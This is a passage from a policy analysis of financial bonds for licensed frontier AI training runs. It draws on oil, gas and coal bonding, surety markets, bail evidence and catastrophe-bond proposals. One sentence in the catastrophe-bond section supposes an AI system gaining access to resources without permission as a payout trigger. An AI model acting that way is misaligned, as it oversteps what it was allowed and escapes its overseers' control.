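Ability to pay is easier to measure. A bond set at 3% of revenue, the percentage in the EU's maximum fine, would be $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in revenue. For a start-up with $500 million in revenue, it would be $15 million, even if investors had funded an identical training run and the start-up could gain as much by cheating. For Google, whose revenue passed $300 billion in 2023, it would be more than $9 billion, mostly because of its advertising revenue.

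One proposal for UK legislation avoids this problem by capping fines at the estimated compute cost of the largest model the company has trained, released or not. The regulator would calculate that cost using the lowest commercial price per operation over the previous 12 months. Within the cap, the fine would depend on how far the company had departed from the rules. The proposal suggests using turnover for specialised biological models, because these can be dangerous but cheap to train, which would make the compute-based cap too low.

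For the hypothetical run, the cap would be $1.4 billion. A bond could use the same measure, as long as it included the planned run as well as past ones. Otherwise a company training its first large model would post a very small bond.

This table compares the results, again assuming that cheating raises the chance of forfeiture by 40 percentage points.

| Basis | Bond | Largest gain it would deter |
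|---|---|---|
| Cost of investigating the hidden data centre | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected harm from skipping the precaution | $250 million | $100 million |
| Gain from an ordinary violation | $500 million | $200 million |
| 36% of the compute cost | $500 million | $200 million |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $480 million |
| The whole compute cost | $1.4 billion | $560 million |
| Gain from winning a race | $5 billion | $2 billion |
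| Worst harm in the example | $10 billion | $4 billion |

The gain from cheating seems the right target for the bond, and a share of the compute cost is probably the best practical substitute. The regulator can calculate that cost before training begins, and a licensee can't reduce it much without training a smaller model. But the compute cost is only loosely related to the gain. If the price of an accelerator-hour fell from $2 to $1, a bond of 36% of the compute cost would halve to $250 million, although cheating might be worth as much as before. The regulator would have to review the percentage as prices changed.

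### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that a bond requirement changes behaviour comes from oil and gas wells. Operators are supposed to plug a well when it stops producing, but plugging brings in no money. A small company may instead go bankrupt and leave an "orphan" well for the state. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a change in Texas law that made it harder for companies to leave wells this way.

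A law Texas passed in June 2001 required every operator, from March 2002, to have a bond when it renewed its annual licence. The standard bond was $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with a hundred or more. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, so careless companies faced higher premiums.

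The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, assigns each company its renewal month, and companies can't change it. A company with a March renewal needed a bond almost a year before one with a February renewal. Boomhower could therefore compare bonded and unbonded companies in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports no evidence that companies with different renewal months differed in output or number of leases beforehand.

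The requirement raised the share of companies leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of around 10%. Most of the additional companies that left were small. The percentages below are for companies that were already producing before 1997, and each year runs from March to February.

| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
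| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The low figures for 2003 suggest that some of the companies that left in 2002 would soon have left anyway.

Among the smallest 80% of companies, output fell by about 5% when the bond requirement began to apply to them. Boomhower repeated the test for the three years before and the three years after, when renewals imposed no new requirement, and found no measurable effect. Much of the lost output moved to other companies. In the year of the change, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of companies passed to an unrelated operator, compared with 9.0% in the adjacent years. Boomhower found that most of the reallocated production went to larger companies with better environmental records.

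Companies leaving the industry went from orphaning about 16 wells a month in total to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69%.

These environmental figures are less certain than the output figures because they compare Texas before and after the law instead of using the assigned renewal months, so they could reflect other changes at the same time. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51% and gave a 7.5-point rise in departures, slightly more than the estimates from Texas alone.

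The result is encouraging for bonds but is weak evidence about the richest AI developers. Four-fifths of the Texas companies had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year, in 2010 dollars. The smallest fifth earned less than $26,601, so a $25,000 bond could equal a year's revenue for some of them. Large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, according to the American Economic Association. A developer with $40 billion in revenue is more like these large drillers, though the thinly funded subsidiary described earlier is closer to a small one.

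An operator can also avoid the cost of cleaning up a well by selling it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells they tracked produced similar amounts after a sale but were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer might likewise sell a finished model to a company with few assets. The licence could prevent this by keeping the seller's bond in force until the buyer posted one of the same size.

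### How oil and gas bonds fell behind

The Texas bonds changed behaviour even though they covered only a small fraction of the cost of cleanup. According to an analysis by ProPublica and the news organisation Capital & Main, Texas held $565 million in bonds against a projected cleanup cost of $37.9 billion. Across 15 states that produce nearly all the country's oil and gas, bonds totalled $2.7 billion, less than 2% of the projected $151.3 billion cost.

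A company compares the bond with its own gain, while the public's bill depends on the number of wells and the cost of plugging them. A bond large enough to deter a company can therefore be far too small to cover the public's costs. For an AI licence, a $500 million bond might deter a hidden training run but pay for only 5% of a $10 billion accident.

Regulators have also found it hard to increase a bond after a company gets into trouble. Remnant, which took over several hundred ageing wells in New Mexico, had posted about $1.5 million together with a related company, but cleaning up their wells could cost the state $67 million. When the state asked for about $3 million more, the companies provided less than a tenth and kept pumping. ProPublica estimates that the wells had earned about $2 billion over their lifetimes, much of it under earlier owners. An AI regulator should therefore collect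 the full amount before training starts, when the licensee still needs permission and its investors are still willing to pay.

The federal government tried to raise its minimum bonds for onshore oil and gas leases in 2024, but a rule proposed by the Bureau of Land Management, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), would reverse the increase.

| What the bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Minimum proposed in June 2026 |
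|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| All of an operator's leases in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| All of its leases nationwide | $150,000 | Bond type abolished | $150,000, if the Bureau restores this type |

Operators originally had until June 2026 to meet the higher statewide minimum, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave them another year.

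Even the 2024 minimum is low for a company with many wells. An operator with 300 wells in one state could meet it with $1,667 per well, and the proposal would reduce that to $83. Under the old system, the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells at $671 per well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog citing the Bureau's figures. Plugging a conventional well typically costs $10,000 to $50,000, and a complex modern one can cost $1 million or more, according to *BLM Moves to Subsidize Dirty Drilling, Cut Out the Public* by NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the proposal.

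The Bureau of Land Management argues that high minimum bonds tie up capital and that small operators may be unable to get them, because sureties demand collateral and high premiums. It accepts that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to operate responsibly and reclaim well sites, so it reviews each bond at least every five years and demands more from risky companies. This is reasonable in principle, but it relies on the kind of late increase that New Mexico failed to get from Remnant.

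Offshore bonds went through a similar cycle with much larger sums. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that bonds and other financial assurance covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in decommissioning costs. A rule issued in 2024 would have required another $6.9 billion in assurance. In *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management proposes to replace that rule and reduce the required assurance by about $6.2 billion.

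Part of the reduction comes from using a lower estimate of the cost of removing each offshore facility. The 2024 rule used the government's P70 estimate, which has a 70% chance of covering the full cost, and the proposal would use the P50 estimate, which has a 50% chance. That change lowers the estimate of total offshore liabilities only from about $41 billion to $35 billion, so most of the $6.2 billion must come from exempting more companies. The proposal would exempt a company from providing extra security if it had a credit rating of BB− or better, where the 2024 rule required BBB−. It would also exempt a company if a previous owner of the lease had such a rating, because previous owners remain liable for obligations that arose before they sold.

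The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management considers the 2024 rule an unnecessary burden that ignored the protection previous owners provide. That protection exists only when a failed company has a predecessor to pay. The Bureau itself reports more than 30 bankruptcies among offshore lessees since 2009 and says that losses from them have recently increased. An AI regulator would usually have no previous owner to turn to.

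The larger offshore bonds never materialised. Several states and industry groups sued in June 2024, before the rule took effect, and in April 2025 the court paused the case so that the new administration could reconsider the rule. The following month, the Interior Department said it would revise it (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management*). Public comment on the replacement closed on 15 May 2026 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*).

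In September 2026, New Mexico's State Land Office raised the minimum bond on state land to $150,000, from between $10,000 and $25,000, the first increase in 40 years, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Companies with a record of violations may have to post more. Industry groups dispute the office's authority to make these changes, so the office has asked a court to confirm it.

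If an AI law left the bond amount entirely to a regulator, developers could expect a fight over it after every change of government. A fixed sum in the law would be harder to lower but would soon be out of date. Congress could instead write a formula into the statute, such as a percentage of the compute cost, and let the regulator update the compute prices.

### Bonds for risks nobody can yet estimate

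The offshore agencies can calculate a P70 figure because companies have removed many platforms and reported what it cost. No comparable record exists for accidents caused by frontier AI. Environmental economists have faced this problem with other new technologies, and some have proposed bonds as a solution.

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, considered activities too new for past experience to show how likely serious damage is. The authority would base the bond on the worst loss it considered plausible and revise it as research improved its knowledge. A company that wanted a smaller bond would have a reason to pay for that research.

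*A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes that a company deposit the best current estimate of the largest potential damage in an interest-bearing account. The company would get money back as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than the authority had feared, so the burden of proof would fall on the company instead of the public. If damage did happen, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensation.

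If the worst plausible harm from the hypothetical run were $10 billion, the licensee would post a $10 billion bond. At the carrying cost assumed earlier, 8% a year for cash, the bond would cost $800 million a year, more than half the compute bill. If the licensee then persuaded the regulator that the worst case was only $2 billion, it would save $640 million a year, so it would have a strong incentive to study the dangers of its own model.

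The licensee would have a strong incentive to produce reassuring test results. A mining company can show an inspector a filled pit, but an AI developer can show only that its tests did not find a dangerous capability, and better tests might find one next year. The regulator would need its own researchers, or independent ones whom the licensee paid for but did not choose.

The worst case is also much harder to agree on for AI than for a mine. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, which no bond could cover, while others consider the idea far-fetched. Depending on whom the regulator believed, the bond could be $1 billion or too large for any company to post. Shavell's result that the best asset requirement is lower than the full potential harm is another reason not to set the bond as high as the worst-case harm.

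Genetically modified crops are perhaps a closer comparison to AI than mines are. *Using Environmental Bonds to Regulate the Risks of GM Crops* (Mooney and Gerard, 2003) examines bonds for them. A mine stays where it is, but pollen can carry a new gene into a neighbour's field or a wild relative of the crop. The effects may take years to appear, and by then several companies may have sold seeds with similar genes. A regulator holding a bond from one of them would have to prove whose gene caused the damage.

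Copied AI weights raise the same difficulties. People can alter them, combine them with other software and pass them on, and the original developer can't recall them. Suppose a criminal uses a modified model in a cyberattack three years after its release. Before taking the developer's deposit, the regulator would have to establish which model it was and whether the attack would have succeeded without it. A bond that covers only the conduct of the training run avoids these questions, but it doesn't pay the victims.

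*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1993) sets out the main objections to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions on contracts.

Moral hazard arises when one party can behave badly because the other can't see what it is doing. If the regulator returns a deposit whenever no damage appears, a careless company that gets lucky recovers all its money. This problem is serious for frontier AI because outsiders can't easily see how carefully a developer trained its model. Forfeiture triggers such as a missing hash or an unreported chip reduce the problem, but only for the duties they cover. The regulator may also find a breach in order to keep the money. Paying forfeited bonds to the Treasury, as under the satellite rules, would at least stop the regulator from profiting directly.

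Liquidity constraints may prevent a company from raising the deposit even when its project is worthwhile. This matters little for a developer with $40 billion in revenue that has to post a $500 million bond. It would be a severe obstacle if that developer had to post $10 billion, or if a new company had to post several hundred million.

The legal objection to a large bond is that courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that far exceeds the actual loss. This objection is probably weaker for AI licences than for private contracts, because Congress could authorise the bond by statute and publish the forfeiture schedule in advance. A licensee could still argue in court that forfeiting $500 million for a harmless breach was excessive.

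Shogren and colleagues expected bonds to work best where the costs of damage are well understood, the regulator can observe what companies do, few parties are involved, the bond has a fixed end date, and the harm is reversible. Frontier AI has few developers, and a licence can set an end date, but the costs of damage are very poorly understood and the harm could be irreversible. This favours tying the bond to conduct rather than harm, since the regulator can prove that a checkpoint is missing without knowing what harm might result.

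### Small developers and competition

A flat bond costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the invented run, would spend about $278 million on compute. Suppose no surety will accept the developer, and its capital costs 20% a year because investors consider it risky. Posting $500 million in cash that earned 4% would cost it a net $80 million a year, or 29% of its compute bill. The licensee in the invented case might get a surety bond for 1% a year, or $5 million, which is 0.4% of its much larger compute bill.

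Oil and gas companies make the same complaint. About $6 billion of the $6.9 billion offshore requirement would have fallen on small businesses, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Supports BOEM's Proposed Revisions to Offshore Financial Assurance Requirements* strongly backs the reduction for this reason. (The office represents small businesses within the federal government.)

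In Texas, the departure of small companies was partly a benefit, because those with the worst environmental records left and larger companies with better records took over much of their production. But nobody has shown that small AI developers are more careless than large ones. The market for frontier models also has far fewer companies than the Texas oil industry, which had thousands, so losing even one or two developers could noticeably reduce competition. The remaining companies might then charge more, and the regulator would depend more on a few firms for technical knowledge.

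Scaling the bond to the size of the run would help the smaller developer. At 36% of the compute cost, it would post $100 million, which would cost it $16 million a year. But with the same chances of forfeiture, a $100 million bond deters only violations worth up to $40 million, so a developer that could gain $200 million from a hidden run would still cheat. The regulator could make up for part of the lost deterrence by inspecting smaller developers more often, at public expense.

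Scaling can also favour large companies if the regulator gives discounts for size. According to NRDC, Alaska requires $400,000 per well from an operator with five wells or fewer, but a statewide bond of $30 million from one with more than 1,000 wells, which is less than $30,000 per well. A discount may be fair if large operators are less likely to abandon their wells. A similar discount would be hard to justify in AI, because a large developer may have more places to hide a training run.

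If bonds applied only to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, universities and most start-ups would never have to post one. Developers might then plan runs just below the threshold or divide one project among several subsidiaries, so the regulator would have to add up related runs under common ownership. It would also have to review the threshold as better algorithms allowed smaller runs to produce dangerous models. A gradual increase above the threshold would be better than a jump from nothing to $500 million, because a company slightly over the threshold would have less reason to shrink its run or hide part of it.

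Small developers could share the cost of a bond by paying into a common fund. Many oil states already use fees on production to plug orphan wells, although ProPublica notes that these funds often hold only several million dollars. For example, ten AI developers could each contribute $50 million to a $500 million fund, and the regulator could claim all of it if one of them broke its licence.

But the company responsible would lose only its own $50 million, while the other nine would lose $450 million between them. If cheating raised the chance of forfeiture by 40 percentage points, it would add $20 million to the company's expected loss, a tenth of what the company could gain from an ordinary violation. The other members would have good reason to watch it, but it would be unlikely to let competitors inspect its code and data centres. The pool could try to recover the money from the culprit,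 but a developer that couldn't afford a $500 million bond probably couldn't repay $450 million either. A pool would be more useful for compensating victims of an accident, alongside a smaller individual bond that each developer would forfeit for its own breaches.

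## Who guarantees the money

The licensee in the invented case could deposit the $500 million itself, pay a bank or surety to guarantee it, join a pool with other developers, or ask the regulator to accept its own promise to pay. The cheapest options generally leave the regulator most exposed if the licensee runs out of money.

| Security | Approximate cost per year | Speed of payment | If the licensee goes bankrupt | Who has a reason to monitor |
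|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | $40 million | Days, once the escrow terms are met | Safe, if the agreement keeps other creditors away from it | Nobody except the regulator |
| Letter of credit | $5 million to $10 million, plus any collateral | Days, once the regulator presents the right documents | The bank still has to pay | The bank, but mainly over credit |
| Surety bond | $5 million to $15 million, plus any collateral | Weeks to years, since the surety can contest the claim | The surety still has to pay | The surety, if it might bear a loss |
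| Self-bond | Almost nothing | Whenever the licensee pays | The regulator queues with other creditors | Nobody except the regulator |
| Pool of ten developers | $4 million, plus a share of other members' forfeitures | Days, if the pool holds cash | The pool pays until it is empty | The other members, who have little access |

The letter-of-credit fee is an assumed 1% to 2%, and the other costs use the rates assumed earlier. A letter of credit probably suits the regulator best, because the bank pays when it receives the required documents and does not decide whether a breach took place. The licensee may prefer a surety bond, since a letter of credit usually reduces what its bank will lend it for other purposes.

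### How a surety decides

A surety treats a bond more like a loan than an insurance policy, because the licensee has to reimburse it for any claim it pays. It therefore starts by examining the licensee's accounts. An AI developer with $40 billion in revenue might still lose money every year and owe far more than that on data-centre contracts, so the surety would want to know how long the company could survive if investors stopped funding it.

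The surety would then read the licence to find out what could cost it money. In the schedule proposed earlier, a late hash costs about $1 million, a minor loss. Refusing entry to inspectors for 24 hours costs the full $500 million, so a single uncooperative site manager could forfeit the whole bond in a day.

If the surety is satisfied, the licensee signs an indemnity agreement promising to repay it, and the surety will usually want the parent company to sign too. Without the parent's signature, the surety for the thinly funded subsidiary described earlier would be relying on a company with only $60 million. These agreements commonly let the surety settle a claim over the licensee's objections and demand collateral later if the surety becomes concerned.

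The premium depends on the chance that the surety loses money. Let π be the chance of a full forfeiture in a given year, b the chance that the licensee then can't repay, F the amount forfeited and K the collateral the surety holds. Its expected loss is

π × b × (F − K).

With a 10% chance of forfeiture, a 5% chance of non-payment and no collateral, the expected loss on the $500 million bond is $2.5 million a year, or 0.5% of its value. For a start-up with a 30% chance of non-payment, the expected loss is $15 million a year, or 3%. Forfeiture also makes non-payment more likely, because a company that has just lost $500 million for hiding a training run may well lose its investors too.

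Actual premiums are in the same range. W&T Offshore, an oil and gas producer in the Gulf of Mexico, had $463.3 million in surety bonds at the end of 2024 and paid $7.5 million for its bonds that year, about 1.6% of their value. At that rate, the AI licensee would pay $8.1 million a year. But W&T's bonds mostly cover the removal of wells and platforms, which companies have done many times, and a surety might charge more for a new kind of obligation.

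Many bonds also let the surety cancel by giving notice. If it gave 60 days' notice on day 200 of the training run, the licensee would have to find a replacement by day 260 or stop training with 29 days to go. The licence should keep the surety liable for breaches that happened before the cancellation. Otherwise a surety that heard a rumour about a hidden data centre could escape liability by cancelling before the regulator found it.

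### Whether sureties would guarantee $500 million

The US Treasury certifies sureties for federal bonds and publishes a per-bond limit for each, normally 10% of the company's capital and surplus. Its *List of Certified Companies* (2024) gives limits of $494.4 million for ACE American Insurance Company and $367.5 million for ACE Property and Casualty, so a single $500 million bond is big even for a substantial surety, though some very large insurers have higher limits.

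The U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), which took effect on 1 August, lets a surety write a bond above its limit if it protects the excess through co-insurance, reinsurance or similar arrangements. At its 2024 limit, ACE American would have had to pass on only $5.6 million of the hypothetical bond. A Treasury rule published in the Federal Register (2024) widened the range of reinsurers that sureties can use, and several commenters expected this to increase capacity.

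A surety may not want to guarantee as much as the law allows, however. W&T's $463.3 million in bonds came from several sureties, and among those it later fought in court, the largest had provided about $111 million. If sureties were each willing to risk a similar amount on an AI developer, a $500 million bond would need five of them.

Demand could also strain the surety market. Five licensees would need $2.5 billion in bonds. That is about a third of the $7.8 billion in surety bonds that guaranteed the restoration of US coal mines in 2017, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). The AI bonds would concentrate risk in five companies using similar chips and software, whereas the coal bonds covered mines in more than twenty states. The $5 billion bond for a race would be more than ten times ACE American's limit, and sureties would be very unlikely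 to provide it without collateral.

A surety also has no record of past AI claims from which to estimate π. Nobody knows how often a frontier developer loses a checkpoint or how a court would treat a training segment that an inspector can't reproduce. In coal mining, a regulator may let the surety restore the land itself, which can cost less than paying out the bond, but a surety can't recreate a checkpoint that the licensee never saved.

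A group of sureties would probably still guarantee $500 million for a very rich developer with a parent's indemnity, because they would be relying on the company's ability to repay. They would be more comfortable with clear triggers, such as an unfiled hash, than with a disputed gap in the compute ledger. A start-up might have to put up $500 million in cash as collateral for the same bond. It would then pay the premium on top of the $40 million carrying cost, so it might as well deposit the cash with the regulator.

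### When sureties demand more collateral

A licensee that gets a bond without collateral may have to provide collateral later. W&T's sureties began demanding cash in 2024. The trade magazine Offshore (2024) traced the dispute to federal rules requiring offshore producers to post bonds. W&T sued two sureties in the Sompo group on 14 August 2024. It said it had paid every agreed premium and that its finances hadn't materially changed. The Sompo companies countersued for breach of contract, and three other sureties brought their own cases that autumn.

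According to W&T Offshore, U.S. Fire demanded $93.5 million, the full amount of its bonds, while U.S. Specialty demanded $23 million against bonds of about $111 million. The Sompo companies demanded about $55 million, although the government had already cancelled one of their bonds, leaving about $42 million outstanding. A further demand from a surety that hadn't sued brought the total to about $254.7 million. W&T had $150.7 million in unrestricted cash in June 2026.

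W&T argued that meeting one surety's demand would conflict with the other sureties' demands and encourage them to ask for more. It also accused the sureties of colluding in violation of antitrust law. The sureties called that claim baseless and said the dispute was purely about contracts.

Two of the largest sureties settled in June 2025. They withdrew their demands and agreed that, until 31 December 2026, they would not raise premiums on existing bonds or, except in limited circumstances, ask for collateral, according to W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Settlement Agreement with Majority of Surety Providers* (2025). Later that month, a magistrate judge recommended against ordering W&T to post collateral for two other sureties while the case continued, because they hadn't shown they would suffer irreparable harm without it, according to W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Positive Court Finding Regarding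 Remaining Surety Provider Claims*.

On 19 March 2026 a federal judge approved the recommendation, which covered about $105 million, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *W&T Offshore, Inc. et al v. Endurance Assurance Corporation et al*. The ruling granted interim relief and left the underlying contract claims open. In August 2026 W&T Offshore (2026) said that the litigation was continuing and that its own claims could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, tripled if it won on antitrust. Management based this estimate partly on a preliminary report from the company's damages experts.

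Another oil company did much worse. In November 2026, a Texas federal judge ordered it and a related company to post nearly $28 million in collateral and pay more than $375,000 in damages to a surety (Patti, 2026, *Oil Co. Can't Avoid Order To Post $28M Collateral, Judge Says*). That company was trying to escape a default judgment, so its case is little help in predicting how W&T's will end.

A similar demand in the middle of a training run could be very disruptive. If the AI licensee's sureties asked for half the bond in cash, the licensee would have to find $250 million on top of the $4.8 million a day it was spending on compute. The regulator could require the bond's collateral terms to stay fixed until the final audit. Sureties would charge more for that, or turn down more applicants, but the licensee would find that out before it started training.

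### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A self-bond avoids all these arguments because it has no surety. US coal law lets states accept one from a mine operator with a history of solvency and continuous operation. GAO explains that the operator must also meet one of several financial tests, such as an "A" credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million or US fixed assets of at least $20 million. The operator's self-bonds can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

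Despite these tests, the country's biggest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, all went bankrupt within ten months in 2015 and 2016. They left roughly $3.6 billion in self-bonded obligations, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016). Peabody accounted for nearly $1.4 billion of that, according to HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up*.

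Wyoming Public Media (2018) reported that the bill "nearly fell" on taxpayers. By 2017 regulators held only $1.2 billion in self-bonds from all coal operators, so companies must have replaced or been released from most of the $3.6 billion. Sparing taxpayers depended on bankrupt companies finding other security, which they could do partly because they were still mining and might recover.

GAO found that regulators struggled to judge an operator's financial health and to get replacement security once the operator no longer qualified for self-bonding. Demanding new security from a struggling company may push it into bankruptcy, but waiting may leave the regulator with nothing. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) reviewed coal alongside mineral mining,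 onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only coal allowed self-bonding.

Security that an operator has already posted is much more dependable. A Utah coal operator stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The state later asked for another $195,000 and never received it, but in 2017 it collected the $445,000 the operator had already posted. Operators across the country forfeited more than 450 coal bonds and other securities between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO reports that the money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, with the rest still undecided.

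Under the coal rules, a $500 million self-bond would require tangible US net worth of at least $2 billion. A big AI developer with a market value of hundreds of billions of dollars could still fail this test, because much of its value lies in its staff, its software and what investors expect it to earn. Those expectations could also collapse just when the regulator needed the money. In a US liquidation, penalties that don't compensate for an actual loss generally rank behind ordinary unsecured debts, so a regulator holding a self-bond might recover nothing.

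### Pools that one failure can empty

Some coal states have also tried sharing the risk among mine operators. GAO lists six with bond pools or similar systems: Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia. In most of them, an operator posts a bond for less than the expected cost of restoring its mine and pays into the pool, generally through a fee on each ton of coal. The pool's money helps restore sites that members abandon.

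This works reasonably well when a few small operators fail each year, but badly when a big one does. In 2020 West Virginia's environment department asked a court to put ERP Environmental Fund, a failing operator with roughly a hundred mining permits, into receivership. The department feared that taking over all the sites would overwhelm the state's fund.

Several members can also fail at once. Bankrupt companies accounted for around half of US coal production at the height of the 2015–2016 crisis, according to Mining Technology. AI developers could face a similar shock if investors lost confidence in the whole industry. In the ten-member pool described earlier, a single $500 million forfeiture would empty the fund. The other nine members would then have to contribute another $50 million each, possibly in the middle of a crash, or train without any security behind their licences.

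### Whether guarantors monitor

Supporters of bonding often argue that a guarantor will supervise the company to protect its own money. The best-known evidence comes from bail in the United States. A defendant who can't afford bail pays a bail bond agent a fee, often 10% of the bail, and the agent promises the court the full amount. If the defendant doesn't appear for trial, the agent has a limited time to bring them back before losing the money.

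In *The Fugitive*, Helland and Tabarrok (2004) compared felony defendants in large US counties who had been released before trial in different ways. Because judges don't assign these forms of release at random, Helland and Tabarrok matched defendants who looked similar in court records. Defendants released through a bail bond dealer were 28% less likely to miss trial than similar defendants released on only a promise to return. If 25 in every 100 would otherwise have missed trial, about 18 did. Those who did run were 53% less likely to remain at large for a long time than those who ran after release on a promise.

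The comparison with cash bail is more useful here, because defendants who post cash stand to lose their own money. They missed trial at about the same rate as defendants with a bond dealer. But those with a dealer were 64% less likely to become long-term fugitives, because dealers and the bounty hunters they hire caught so many of those who ran. In this setting, the risk of losing their own money seems to have been enough to get people to court, and the guarantor mainly helped by going after those who didn't come.

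The estimates may overstate what dealers achieve. Dealers choose their customers, and they may know things that don't appear in court records, such as whether a defendant has a reliable mother willing to co-sign. Matching can't account for what only the dealer knows. In 2010 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which collected the data, warned that the data couldn't show whether one form of release worked better than another.

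A surety for an AI developer would have much less reason to monitor than a bail bond dealer. Its expected loss on the hypothetical bond was $2.5 million a year, so halving the chance of forfeiture would save it $1.25 million a year. The 22 re-runs needed to detect a record in which a tenth of the segments were fake would cost $4.4 million. The surety would do better to skip the re-runs and check that the licensee can repay.

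If the surety holds the full $500 million as collateral, it loses nothing from a forfeiture and has no financial reason to monitor what happens in the data centre. If it holds half the bond as collateral, its expected loss is $1.25 million, and halving the chance of forfeiture would save it only $625,000. Full collateral protects the regulator from a surety's reluctance to pay, but it removes most of the reason for having a surety.

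Even a worried surety might struggle to monitor a developer. A bail bond agent can call a defendant's family, but an AI surety would need engineers and access to the training code and chips. Few developers would let employees of several insurance companies near their model weights. The regulator could instead give sureties a summary of each audit, and they could respond by raising premiums or demanding collateral. That would be worthwhile, but the sureties would be reacting to breaches the regulator had already found.

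### Selling the risk to investors

Investors might be able to carry AI risks that are too large for insurers and sureties. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that insurers lack the loss records they need to price extreme AI accidents, and that one accident could cost more than any single insurer could pay. It proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

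Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would help pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get their money back.

The trigger could be a court award, which would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would allow quicker payment if someone could choose an event that reliably indicated a catastrophe. Or the bond could pay once AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total. AI Frontiers also suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it.

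This cover would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another four to six times that amount to compensate for the uncertainty, giving a coupon of 10% to 14%. On $500 million, that is $50 million to $70 million a year, compared with $8.1 million for a surety bond at W&T's rate. Investors charge more partly because nobody repays them after a payout. They might also dislike a bond that loses money when an AI disaster is driving down their technology shares, although AI Frontiers thinks some would hedge by betting against those shares.

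The market would start small. AI Frontiers estimates that if five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, together they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is no more than the hypothetical licence bond for one developer, though the amount of cover could grow if regulators made it compulsory.

Each developer's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices, to encourage safer development. But if a poor rating doubled a $10 million coupon, the extra $10 million a year would hardly discourage a violation worth $200 million to the developer. The index would also depend on auditors finding the violation, which is the same problem the regulator faces.

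A similar academic proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let each developer define the bad outcome that its bond covers. Independent auditors would assess the definition, and investors would demand a higher return if it was vague or likely to cost them money. The supporting model describes the AI system's impact as a random number Z, with mean μ and a spread that depends on s. Investors lose everything if Z falls to a negative threshold τ or below. In equilibrium, they expect the same satisfaction from the bond as from a safe asset:

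(1 − P) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Here P is the chance that investors think the bond will pay out, a measures their dislike of risk, r is the safe asset's return including the original investment, and R is the bond's return if nothing goes wrong. With a = 1 and r = 1.04, a 2% chance of payout gives R of about 1.078, or 7.8% a year. A 4% chance raises that to about 11.9%. A developer can therefore borrow more cheaply if investors believe its system does more good on average. Better disclosure also lowers borrowing costs by reducing s, as long as investors expect an outcome better than the threshold.

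The model supports the claim that investors will charge more for risks they can see. It doesn't cover a developer that hides a data centre, because P is what investors believe, and they don't know about the data centre. Letting the developer write the trigger is also unsuitable for a licence bond, because the developer would be defining its own offence.

Both proposals are meant to compensate people for harm, but a licensee might try to use them to cover its forfeiture, which would weaken the penalty. In the invented case, cheating adds $200 million to the licensee's expected loss. If investors covered 80% of any forfeiture, cheating would add only $40 million, and the ordinary $200 million violation would become very profitable.

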